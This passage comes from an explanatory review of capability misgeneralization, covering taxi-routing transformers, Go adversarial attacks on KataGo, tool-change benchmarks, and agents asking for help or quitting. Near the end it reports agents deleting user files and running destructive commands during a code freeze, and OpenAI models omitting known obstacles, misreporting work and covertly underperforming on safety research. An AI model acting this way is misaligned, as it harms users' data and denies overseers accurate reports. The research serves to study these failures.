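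These results are compatible with the theorem. Reaching one destination is a goal of depth 1, for which the formula gives no limit, and the detours show that the shortest-route network was not competent in general. But the results show that near-perfect performance on one kind of task is poor evidence of a good model.

### A good map and bad directions

The opposite combination is also possible. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the random-walk network. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position from the network's internal activity with at least 90% accuracy. They then edited this activity to move the encoded position to an intersection next to the destination. For 94% of the intersections they tested, the network usually chose the turn that would have been right from the new position, so it was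 using the map to choose its turns.

They also found what they call a "goal compass", a pattern of activity that encodes the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the network still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

According to Beckmann and colleagues, the network makes mistakes because it loses track of the taxi's position. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activity. Late in a long journey, when the destination is still far away, the pattern for the current intersection weakens and another intersection's pattern can take over. The network may then choose a turn that exists at that other intersection but not at the taxi's real position. Training did little to prepare the network for this, because training rides started 9 moves from the destination, compared with a median of 32 in the test that produced the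 strange map.

As a check, the researchers strengthened the correct position signal after every move. The share of journeys without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success in their version of the test with adversarial detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. More than a quarter of the detour journeys still failed, but the main fault seems to have been in keeping track of position. The network's beliefs about where the streets lead were largely correct, though anyone who judged it only by its routes would have blamed those beliefs.

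The original conclusion holds up much better for the network trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues applied the same measurements to both.

| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Intersections identified with at least 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 99.6% |
| Next intersection correctly recovered from the network's activity | 23.5% | 89.2% |
| Typical deviation from a heading set through the goal compass | 25.8° | 18.1° |
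| Success with frequent adversarial detours | 0.0% | 63.1% |

The shortest-route network has a working sense of direction but only a weak map, which makes it a good candidate for capability misgeneralization in the narrow sense. To confirm this, researchers would have to check that its sense of direction still points to the destination on the journeys that fail.

### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

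A model may also make correct predictions for reasons that don't carry over to new problems. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of the planets' positions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. The researchers then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

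F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

The researchers used a program to search for the formula that best described the transformer's answers. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out distance entirely. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time. The researchers conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had learned separate rules of thumb for different tasks.

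They found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. Networks trained on game records almost always proposed legal moves. When the researchers trained one to reconstruct the board, it often got the pieces wrong but produced a board with the same legal moves as the real one. It had learned roughly as much about the board as it needed to predict the next move.

These experiments test how readily a network applies its knowledge to a new task, not what it already represents. Beckmann and colleagues found that the random-walk taxi network also groups intersections by their legal turns, while still telling the individual intersections apart. The grouping helps because a network that confuses two similar intersections will often still make a legal turn. Grouping situations by the available moves is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a world model. The orbit experiment also involved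 no actions, so it bears on means-end beliefs only indirectly. An agent that relied on such rules of thumb could still be right about the consequences of its actions in familiar conditions and wrong elsewhere.

### Looking for plans in a Sokoban player

The taxi networks learned by imitating recorded routes. Researchers have also looked for internal plans in agents trained by reinforcement learning without an explicit transition model. Sokoban is useful for this because the player can push boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so a careless push can make a level impossible to finish.

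*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests whether such an agent represents its future moves before making them. The researchers trained *linear probes*, very simple models that predict a particular fact from a network's activity. One set predicted which squares the agent would later step onto and from which direction, and another predicted where it would later push the boxes.

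A probe might succeed by working out the plan itself instead of finding it in the agent's activity. To guard against this, the researchers kept the probes small, with as few as 160 parameters, and compared them with probes that were given only the picture of the level. If probes predict the agent's future pushes better from its activity than from the picture, the agent has probably computed something about what it is going to do. Richens and colleagues cite this line of work as evidence that agents trained without a model may still learn to plan.

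A prediction of the agent's own moves is not quite a belief about how those moves bring about its goal, since a habit also makes future moves predictable. Editing the representation, as in the taxi experiment, would give stronger evidence of such a belief.

### Does a habit involve a belief?

Some researchers expect even very advanced AI systems to run on many competing heuristics, each triggered by a particular context, with no overall goal. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) discusses this view as an objection to the claim that misaligned AI would seek power. On this view, reward only strengthens habits, and the agent doesn't have to want the reward or represent how its actions lead to it.

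They have two replies. First, this describes how the agent learns but leaves open what it learns, so the network may come to plan internally. They also expect any generally intelligent system to be capable of planning, because planning is so flexible and useful. Second, heuristics can serve goals even without planning, because training selects them for their usefulness.

The second reply may be enough for their argument about power, but it doesn't show that heuristics involve means-end beliefs. Training may have selected the courier's left turn at the river because it was useful, yet the courier may still be unable to use the news that the bridge has closed.

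Whether such a habit counts as a belief depends partly on the theory of belief. Friedl and colleagues distinguish representationalist theories, which define a belief as an internal representation, from dispositionalist theories, which define it by how someone tends to behave. The experiments that edit a network's encoded position test for beliefs in the first sense. The theorem about general agents fits the second sense better because it recovers a model from the agent's choices alone. Richens and colleagues, however, decline to draw conclusions about what the agent knows.

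On either theory, one reliable left turn is very little evidence of a belief. The evidence would be better if the courier also used that road for a different errand on the same street. If the bridge closes and a courier with only a habit keeps turning left, the failure is capability misgeneralization only in the broad sense, because the courier never had a belief that the closure could make false and may not have had a goal either.

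Many agents probably fall between these extremes. The shortest-route taxi network responds when its destination changes but has only fragments of a map, so it may have means-end beliefs about some streets and habits for others.

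## Has this happened to capable systems outside small test worlds?

The best-documented case comes from the board game Go, where programs far stronger than any human lose to a strategy that amateurs can beat. Players have used KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, as a practice partner and analysis tool since 2019, and none of these programs was built to study failure.

### How to beat a superhuman Go program

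In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called *eyes*, is safe because the opponent can't fill both at once. Much of the skill is judging early which groups will survive.

KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the probability of winning from any position. A search then plays out the promising moves and uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions. The amount of search is measured in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. KataGo learned almost entirely by playing against itself.

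Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. Its first strategy, which worked when KataGo played without search, was to get KataGo to pass too early. The attacker could then end the game while ahead on points, and it won 99.9% of games this way. The researchers then added a rule against early passing, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games it played against the protected version.

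A new attacker trained against that version found a different weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large group that forms a loop around some of the attacker's stones. The attacker meanwhile surrounds the loop from outside, and KataGo doesn't respond to the danger until it is too late to save the group.

This *cyclic attack* won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, where the researchers estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, which would take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Yet the attacker loses to human amateurs.

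People can use the attack too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. In ordinary play, the human needs the head start. The world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, received two stones when he beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026).

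### Which belief was false

The rules, board and scoring were the same as in training, but a different opponent steered the game into positions that KataGo had rarely seen. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's developer says that looped groups probably appear in the training games, but very rarely, so the network extrapolates from ordinary groups.

Wu gives an example of a rule of thumb that fails on loops. An eye usually doesn't count if the opponent holds at least two of the four corner points around it. But a group in a loop can survive even when neither of its two eyes counts under this rule. People sometimes misjudge this shape too, but they usually understand it quickly once someone explains it.

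KataGo wrongly evaluated its looped group as safe. For most of a typical lost game, it estimated its chance of winning at over 99%. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the attacker captured the group.

There is good evidence that KataGo was still trying to win. Its search chooses moves by their estimated chance of winning, and the rules determine the result of a finished game. Wang and colleagues also found that with more search, KataGo judged the decisive positions more accurately and lost less often. Like the courier's new map, extra search gives the program more information about where its moves lead without changing what it is trying to achieve. The improvement therefore counts against the possibility that the network had come to value loops for their own sake, much as the CoinRun agent's critic seemed to value the wall.

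Wu has pointed out that KataGo consistently misjudges which groups survive when there is a large loop but solves similar problems when there isn't one, so the failure wasn't a general lack of skill either. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity in two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed the loop in one of them. The activity was fairly similar up to the 25th layer, then differed strongly in a few channels of the 26th. Training on looped positions changed the same channels. This narrows down where the misjudgement arises but doesn't prove that those channels cause it.

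KataGo's failure on loops differs from a failure to read *ladders*, zigzag chases across the board that human players learn early and meet in ordinary games. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained a small conventional network on a million human games, and it recognised ladders with only 59% accuracy. That network lacked the skill to read a common pattern, whereas KataGo could judge groups but its skill did not transfer to loops.

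KataGo therefore fits the narrow definition of capability misgeneralization better than any game-playing agent discussed so far. But the attacker had to search for the weakness, using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training. Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited it before, although KataGo had been in public use for years. The case shows that a very capable system can have a serious false belief of this kind, but it gives little evidence about how often ordinary changes in a system's surroundings would expose one.

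### Attempts to repair the weakness

From December 2022, 0.08% of the practice games in KataGo's training run started from looped positions. This soon worked against the original attacker, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version of KataGo that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further against the new networks, and it started winning again with a slightly different loop.

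Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two new ones. In one of the new defences, KataGo went through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo trained against it. The other addressed a possible problem with KataGo's convolutional network, which mainly combines information from neighbouring points. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local method of judging groups that fails on large ones. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

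The table shows how often cyclic attacks beat each program. The researchers trained or retrained an attacker for each defence.

| Program | Visits per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, without training on loops | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo in May 2023, with some training on loops | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo in December 2023, with more | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo in May 2024, with more again | 65,536 | 56% |
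| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers had different amounts of training and the transformer was a weaker player overall, so the rows don't strictly rank the defences. But every defended program lost a large share of its games. Because the transformer lost too, the convolutional network can't be the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since a program that plays only against itself may settle on a way of judging groups that its opponent never challenges.

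In the nine-round defence, KataGo learned to beat each attacker it trained against, usually more than 95% of the time at 256 visits, but this skill transferred narrowly. The next attacker changed the size or position of the loop, or the shape of the stones inside it, and often won again. These differences are subtle to human players and don't make the attack harder for them to defend against. The training still had some value, because one new attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096.

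Ju and colleagues had a more encouraging result with a network that alternates between the two designs. In their tests on 24 of the games that Wang and colleagues published, their measure of the attack's chance of success fell from 70% to 24%. However, they used small networks trained on human games and tested an existing attack. The defences that Tseng and colleagues studied also did well until someone trained a new attacker against them.

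In the most recent assessment of the defence, an interview Go Magic published in March 2026, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but he calls the underlying problem "still unsolved". A large enough loop combined with an unusual arrangement of other groups can still fool it, and there are too many combinations to cover with examples. KataGo has since added support for transformers, which are stronger for the same amount of computation. That change alone probably won't remove the weakness, given how the vision transformer fared.

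### Language-model agents and changed tools

Language-model agents act by calling tools, which are programs that search a database, book a flight or edit a file. Developers often rename these tools, change the inputs they require or withdraw them. An agent that learned the old version may then have the right goal but be wrong about which call achieves it.

*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) provides the cleanest test of this. It examines whether agents trained on recordings of successful runs learn what each action does or just learn to produce certain command names. The researchers replaced the action names in two existing collections of tasks, AgentBench and AgentGym, with synonyms. Several reviewers checked that each new name meant the same as the old one and made the action neither easier nor harder to work out. An agent that used an old name received an error that described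 the action as invalid or deprecated.

This test makes clear what changed and which belief would be false. An agent that keeps issuing the old command is acting as though it still works. The comparison also separates a lack of skill from a failure to transfer. An agent that fails with both sets of names never learned the task, while one that fails only with the new names had a skill that depended on the wording.

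The agent's goal is easier to check here than in a game, because its commands are readable. Suppose an agent has to craft a wooden table, and the command "craft" has been renamed "make". If it repeatedly tries to "craft" the table, it is probably still pursuing the task. If it starts crafting something else, its goal is in doubt. A score that counts only completed tasks would be the same for both failures.

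*MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) tests more extensive changes. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting language models to tools, and an MCP server is a program that offers a set of tools. The benchmark gives 12 models the same tasks with the original servers and with versions that have gone through three and five rounds of changes. A language model grades each attempt from 1 to 10 on whether it fulfilled the task and on how well the agent planned.

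Earlier studies found that agents fail mostly because they retrieve the wrong tools for a task. *MCPEvol-Bench* therefore gives every agent a fixed set of candidate servers, so a lower score on the changed servers can't be due to a failed search for tools. The score might still be lower because the changed tools are harder to use. Blüml and colleagues addressed this possible difference in difficulty in Atari games by choosing changes that made the games easier for people.

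A withdrawn tool is the closest equivalent of the courier's closed bridge, because the agent has to find another way to get the same result. In *The World Won't Stay Still*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) built a system that can add, remove or modify tools in simulated online shopping and airline booking. It represents the environment as a graph, so a change carries through to every tool and database that depends on it. Otherwise, an agent might fail only because the experimenters had left two parts of the environment inconsistent.

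A changed tool isn't necessarily a shift from a general-purpose model's training. The original version of a server may have been as unfamiliar to the model as the later ones, and a model that reads each tool's current description before using it may not be relying on what it learned about that tool in training. The test with synonyms avoids this problem for agents whose training recordings used the old names.

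Tool descriptions can also mislead an agent when the tools have not changed. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) cites earlier research in which small edits to the descriptions dramatically changed which tools models preferred. Its own experiments are about repairing faulty calls after a model has made them, when a tool's interface has changed but its function has not.

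### When a coding agent loses the files

In July 2025, Google's coding agent Gemini CLI lost files belonging to a user, Anuraag Gupta, while moving them into a new folder. Gupta's account, *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, includes the agent's explanation. The agent wrote that its command to create the folder had "likely failed silently". It had then moved the files to a folder that didn't exist and wrongly concluded that the moves had succeeded. The original folder was empty, and the agent could not find the files.

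If this explanation is right, the agent falsely believed that the new folder existed and that the files had arrived there. Its goal seems to have been the intended one, because creating a folder and moving files into it is a sensible way to carry out the request. Nothing in the account suggests that it wanted to delete anything.

But the explanation is the agent's reconstruction, written after the loss, and the word "likely" shows that the agent had not confirmed it. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 21 July and links to what it calls a purported record of the full session. The evidence is therefore one user's report and the commands and messages that the user saved.

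There is no evidence of a distribution shift between the agent's training and this session. Commands sometimes fail without a clear message on ordinary computers, and the agent may just have been bad at checking its work. Gupta, who used the underlying model for everyday tasks, thought the coding tool was slow and unreliable in general, which also suggests a lack of skill. Without a shift, this is an instrumental mistake in Badea and Artus's sense, not capability misgeneralization.

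Researchers could test this by giving the agent the same task on three computers: one where it can create the folder, one where the attempt fails with a clear error message, and one where the attempt fails silently, with no message. If the agent coped with the first two but lost files on the third, it would have the basic skill but depend on error messages to notice failures. To show misgeneralization, the researchers would also need evidence that silent failures were rare or absent in its training.

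Other reports of data loss are harder to interpret. In *CRITICAL BUG*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reports that the company's Antigravity agent wiped an entire hard drive. The agent apologised and blamed "a code error", which doesn't identify any false belief.

The AI Incident Database also lists a case in which an agent from the software company Replit reportedly ran destructive commands during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. The company using the agent lost production data. The database describes the two incidents as similar, but the Replit agent reportedly did something it had no authority to do. It may have misunderstood the freeze or disregarded it, and only a misunderstanding would be a mistake about means.

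## Can an agent notice that its strategy has stopped working?

If Gemini CLI's explanation of the lost files is right, the agent kept moving files after its plan had failed, and checking the destination folder would have revealed the problem. An agent can notice that its strategy is failing when its inputs look unlike those in training, when its actions have outcomes it didn't predict, or when it stops getting closer to its goal.

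### What an agent can monitor

Engineers can measure how unfamiliar an input is by training a separate model on the inputs the agent met in training. One such model, Deep-SVDD, learns to turn these inputs into points that fit inside the smallest possible sphere. The *anomaly score* of a new input is the distance from its point to the centre, and an alarm goes off if the score is higher than, say, 95% of the scores in training. A method that needs less computation uses the agent's own uncertainty instead. If a policy nearly always gave its most likely action a probability above 60% in training and now gives it 30%, the situation may be new to the agent.

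An agent with a transition model can check its predictions after each action by calculating its surprise, −log p̂(s′ | s, a), where p̂ is the probability the model gave to the state that actually followed. If a courier expects the bridge to be open 99% of the time, the courier's surprise is 0.01 when the bridge is open and 4.6 when it is closed. An agent without a transition model may still have a critic, in which case it can compare the reward it receives with the reward the critic predicted.

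To tell whether it is making progress, an agent needs a measure of its distance from the goal, or at least a clock. If deliveries over the bridge take 4 steps and the parcel is still in the van after 20, something has probably gone wrong. An agent can also fail to make progress while all its predictions come true, for example by walking in a circle.

Whether an agent notices a lack of progress depends on the goal it measures progress against. The courier at the barrier wants to deliver the parcel and can see that it is still in the van. The courier who only wants to go north arrives on time, so he sees nothing wrong. Lack of progress should therefore be a more useful signal of capability misgeneralization than of goal misgeneralization.

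### When to raise the alarm

Finding the bridge closed once proves little, since it was closed on 1% of trips even in training. The courier can instead keep a running total, a method statisticians call a cumulative-sum test. It adds 1 each time the bridge is closed and subtracts 0.5 each time the bridge is open, but never lets the total fall below 0. When the total reaches a chosen alarm level, the courier stops trusting the old belief.

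Suppose the alarm level is 2 and the courier finds the bridge open, closed, open, closed and closed. The totals after the five trips are 0, 1, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, so the alarm goes off on the fifth trip. The table shows how long an alarm takes on average, starting from a total of 0.

| Alarm level | Trips until a false alarm (bridge closed 1% of the time) | Trips until a true alarm (closed 90% of the time) | Trips until a true alarm (closed 60% of the time) |
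|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 2 | about 10,000 | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| 3 | about 960,000 | 3.6 | 6.8 |

Raising the level from 1 to 2 makes false alarms about 100 times rarer, but the courier makes about one extra trip before noticing the larger change and two or three before noticing the smaller one. When the bridge is closed 90% of the time, the courier loses 4 points on each extra trip compared with taking the road. A courier who wrongly avoids the bridge after a false alarm loses more, 4.9 points per trip, until they try it again.

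These figures assume that closures are independent. If ordinary repairs close the bridge for three days at a time, every repair will trigger a false alarm, even at the highest alarm level in the table. Waiting for more evidence is also a poor policy when the first mistake is irreversible, as it can be for an agent that deletes files.

Prediction errors can also appear too late to help. KataGo often predicted a win with high confidence until just before it lost its looped group, so a running total of these errors would have stayed near zero until then.

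### Why a changed world can look familiar

A detector of unfamiliar inputs estimates how common a situation s was in training, which depends on p(s). The courier's false belief is about p(s′ | s, a), the probability of what follows an action a. Closing the bridge changes what follows a left turn at the junction by the river, but the junction itself looks the same, so the detector can't pick up the closure from there.

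The same would happen in a CoinRun level where the agent's jump had become weaker. The opening picture could match one from training exactly, so a detector that checked only pictures might not detect the change until the agent was falling into a chasm. Heavy snow could cause the opposite error, a false alarm, because every street would look unfamiliar even though the roads still led to the same places.

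An input can also look normal because the agent's network ignores the part that changed. That seems to have happened in the most detailed experiments on agents that ask for help.

### Asking for help in CoinRun

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) repeated the moved-coin experiment on 1,000 CoinRun levels, but let the agent ask for help at any step. When it asked, an expert trained on levels with moved coins chose that one action for it. They compared methods for deciding when to ask at many rates of asking, because the cost of a supervisor's time varies so much between applications.

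The researchers first tried five rules for asking for help, all based on the agent's uncertainty about what to do. All five did better than never asking, and they didn't differ significantly from each other. But the agent mostly asked at the far wall, after it had already run past the coin. The researchers suggest it may have asked there because it had found no coin and the level wasn't ending as expected. If so, the agent was responding to a failed prediction, not to the coin's unfamiliar position.

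The alarm thresholds provide further evidence that the agent hardly noticed the change. The researchers set them using the agent's uncertainty in training, so that a 20% threshold would have made it ask on 20% of training steps. At each threshold, the agent asked almost exactly as often in the test as it would have in training, so moving the coin had barely affected its overall confidence.

Deep-SVDD did slightly better than the uncertainty rules when applied to the picture, and clearly better when applied to the activity in the agent's network. But asking at random, with a fixed probability at every step, worked about as well as Deep-SVDD and significantly better than the uncertainty rules. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random asking helps because some requests come early, before the agent has passed the coin.

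To find out how much better a detector could be, they trained two asking rules directly on the test levels, which designers usually can't do. Both far outperformed every other method. The rule that used the picture triggered requests on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The rule that used only the agent's internal activity triggered them on 6.1% of steps when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. Its requests tended to come near ledges, where many of the coins were.

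The researchers conclude that the agent's network doesn't represent the coin at all, so no detector that relies on the network's activity could detect that the coin has moved. That may be slightly too strong, since the network could also have represented the coin weakly, and the rule used ledges instead because they were a more useful clue. In either case, the network's activity was a poor way to detect this change.

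Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a follow-up by Czempin and colleagues (2026) in which the expert, once asked for help, took over for the rest of the level. Two simple rules worked best. Under one, the agent asked for help when its most probable action had a low probability, and under the other, it asked with a fixed probability at every step. More sophisticated detectors, including Deep-SVDD, did no better than deciding at random at the start of each level whether to ask.

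Plaut compares the fixed-chance rule to a person reasoning that they have worked on a task for a while without solving it and should probably ask for help. The rule doesn't track elapsed time, but it has a similar effect. At a 1% chance per step, an agent that finishes a level in 50 steps will have asked about 40% of the time, and one still going after 300 steps will have asked 95% of the time. The expert therefore takes over most of the levels that take many steps.

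According to Plaut, all the methods had moderate success at best, and the fixed-chance rule works only because running to the wall in CoinRun is harmless. If the wrong goal were dangerous, help might arrive too late. Plaut suggests testing this by changing the game so that the agent dies when it reaches the wrong goal.

Both studies involve an agent with a wrong goal. Failure might be easier to detect in an agent that wanted the coin but had a weakened jump, because each failed jump would contradict its predictions and the coin would stay out of reach. A similar experiment could test this by weakening the jump and leaving the coin where it was in training.

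Designers have to prepare a rule for when an agent should ask for help before they know what will change. *YRC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark that covers simple grid worlds, Procgen games and a simulated robot arm, uses a weakened copy of each agent as a substitute for the unknown change. The copy had about half the usual training in the games, or 10 demonstrations instead of 100 for the arm. It makes mistakes in familiar situations, and designers can use these to develop the rule. But these mistakes come from a lack of skill, and an agent that goes wrong because of an outdated belief may be much more confident.

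### Rejecting a target before acting

Planning agents can avoid some failures before they move. The check for unreachable targets that Zhao and colleagues added to their planners estimates D(s, g), the number of steps from a state *s* to a target *g*. As *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* explains, the check learns from each move to a new state s′ by updating

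D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g)

D is 0 once the agent has reached the target, and infinite if the episode has ended elsewhere. If the target is unreachable, D never reaches 0, so the updates keep raising the estimate of D. The check outputs a probability for each number of steps up to a limit. A planner that looks one step ahead can then reject a predicted next state if the check assigns a low probability to reaching it in one step.

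An agent only experiences states it can reach, so a check trained on those alone might never learn what an impossible target looks like. The thesis therefore adds two kinds of training example. Targets invented by the planner teach the check about states that can't exist, and states the agent reached in other episodes teach it about states that exist but are now out of reach.

In the thesis's sword-and-shield game, about 3% of the planner's targets were impossible and about 5% were real states that the agent could no longer reach. These errors matter more for some planners because they commit to a whole chain of targets. If each target has an 8% chance of being unreachable, independently of the others, about a third of five-target chains will contain at least one unreachable target. The search can make this worse by favouring chains that look better than they are.

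The test levels had new layouts but the same rules as in training. If a rule changed, the check would be as outdated as the agent, and would still estimate that the courier could reach the customer over the bridge in 4 steps. The check could stop the courier from planning a trip to a street that doesn't exist, but not from driving to the closed bridge. Its estimates could still help afterwards, because a courier who expected to take 4 steps and has taken 20 has good reason to suspect that the route no longer works.

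### What language-model agents notice

When a command fails, a language-model agent often gets an error message in plain words, which should make trouble easier to notice. Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) found in *HiL-Dynamics* that this isn't always enough. They studied coding agents that combine a language model with a *harness*, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools. OpenAI's Codex harness, running GPT-5.5, often submitted its work despite visible errors.

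*HiL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents know when to ask a person for missing information. Leading models solved 75–89% of the tasks when they had all the information, but only 4–24% when they had to detect the gaps themselves.

Instructions tuned to encourage asking questions helped some agents much more than others. The share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts rose from 7% to 53% for Codex and from 3% to 15% for Anthropic's Claude Code. Codex responded most to being told that it would fail the task if it didn't ask, and its questions per attempt rose from 0.5 to 4.7. Claude Code responded more to a ban on inferring answers from the existing code.

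This suggests that Codex could recognise many of the gaps but strongly tended to carry on anyway. Even so, all the agents did much worse than they did with full information. In the study, agents had more trouble knowing when to ask than asking a good question.

Missing instructions differ from a failing strategy. These models also date from the first half of 2026, and OpenAI describes its later model GPT-6 Astra as better at asking focused questions when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, it can ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the reply.

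### Confidence and the option to quit

A model's confidence could also help show when its strategy has stopped working. A model is *calibrated* if the answers it gives with 80% probability are right 80% of the time. Plaut and colleagues tested 15 language models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. As in earlier work, the models trained only to predict text were well calibrated, but those further trained for chat were not, regardless of capability.

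The chat models' probabilities still helped to predict which answers were right, and did so better in more capable models. Probabilities like these can be used to flag mistakes even if they are badly calibrated. Plaut describes a badly calibrated model that always assigns 0.9 to its correct answers and 0.8 to its wrong ones. Flagging every answer below 0.85 would catch all of its mistakes. But an agent carrying out a long task has to judge a whole series of actions, and Plaut acknowledges that multiple-choice questions don't reflect such work.

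*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents would stop when they were unsure. It gave 12 language models 144 tasks with simulated tools, such as a bank account or a smart lock. The instructions were harmless but left out important details. In one task, the user asks the agent to give Alice Smith access for a delivery, and the agent risks letting in the wrong person. Another language model scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

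| Addition to the prompt | Average change in safety | Average change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may quit at any time | +0.17 | −0.01 |
| The agent must quit in certain situations, such as when it can't rule out harm | +0.40 | −0.03 |

Merely allowing the agents to quit had a fairly small effect, which Bonagiri and colleagues attribute to a "compulsion to act". Results also varied widely between models. When told that it must quit in certain situations, Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks, and its safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22 while its helpfulness barely changed. GPT-4o also became much safer, but its helpfulness fell from 1.16 to 0.85. Llama 3.1 8B never quit.

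An agent can abandon most of its tasks and remain about as helpful. Bonagiri and colleagues suggest that this is because the agents mostly quit tasks they would have failed or handled badly anyway. Without the option to quit, the agents' helpfulness scores were mostly around 1 out of 3 or lower, so quitting could not reduce them much.

The experiment doesn't show that quitting itself made the agents safer, because the stricter prompt also told them to consider possible harm. Plaut, who worked on the study, plans to compare that prompt with one that urges safety without mentioning quitting. The tasks tested whether agents hold back before a risky action, but an agent that sees no risk in its old method would have no reason to quit until the method had failed, and might not quit then either.

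### Noticing a problem without reporting it

An agent may notice an obstacle and still not tell its user. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment evaluations, but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes this phrase from the models' system card, OpenAI's safety report on them. The wording implies that the models noticed these obstacles but failed to report them.

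OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 partly because the model sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had and hadn't done, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI's researchers also found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes reported obstacles that didn't exist when it worked on safety research, as Mowshowitz describes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

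Researchers who want to know whether an agent noticed a failure should compare its final report with the record of its commands. If a command fails and the agent then tries something different, it probably noticed, whatever its report says. If it repeats the command or carries on as though it had worked, it may have missed the failure, or noticed it and failed to respond. It is unclear which happened with Shah and colleagues' sphere-visiting agent, which received its penalties as an input but kept following the misleading partner.

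An agent that gets around an obstacle can still cause trouble by not reporting it. If a courier finds a bridge closed, takes another route and reports only that the package was delivered, the firm will keep sending other couriers to the bridge.

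## Can an agent repair its strategy while it is running?

An agent that notices its strategy is failing still has to find a better one, often without help from its designers. Researchers call changing strategy during use *test-time adaptation*. The agent may retrain its model of the world, estimate which conditions it now faces, switch to a stored strategy, or use new information from text. These methods differ greatly in how much new experience they need.

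### Retraining the transition model

An agent with a learned transition model can keep learning after deployment. It records what its actions now lead to and trains the model on these records until the predictions fit again. It then uses the corrected model to make a new plan or retrain its policy. DreamerV3, a widely used agent of this kind, retrains its policy mostly on experience that the model simulates.

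In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, Domberg and Schildbach (2026) automated the whole process. Their version of DreamerV3 predicts the next 15 steps and compares the predictions with what happens. If the errors move more than three standard deviations from their running average, the agent starts retraining, using only experience from after the change. It stops when its prediction errors, its rewards and several internal measures of learning have settled.

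Domberg and Schildbach tested this on a simulation of ANYmal, a four-legged robot, after training it to walk for 25 million steps. They cut the speed of the three motors in its right hind leg to a third, and the robot began to trip and occasionally fall. Over nine runs, it took an average of about 5,000 steps, or four minutes, to walk steadily again. They also show a failed run, in which the measures never settled and the system ended the attempt.

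They then moved an agent from a simulator to a real one-tenth-scale model car. The car crashed at first, drove steadily after about 8 minutes, and earned as much reward as in the simulator after a little over half an hour. When the researchers put socks on its rear wheels, it sometimes spun out on corners, and its reward fell by about 20%. The agent learned to drive slightly slower. The socks hardly affected the average prediction error because they mainly disturbed one of the predicted quantities, the speed at which the car turned. The system monitors errors in predicted reward as well as this average.

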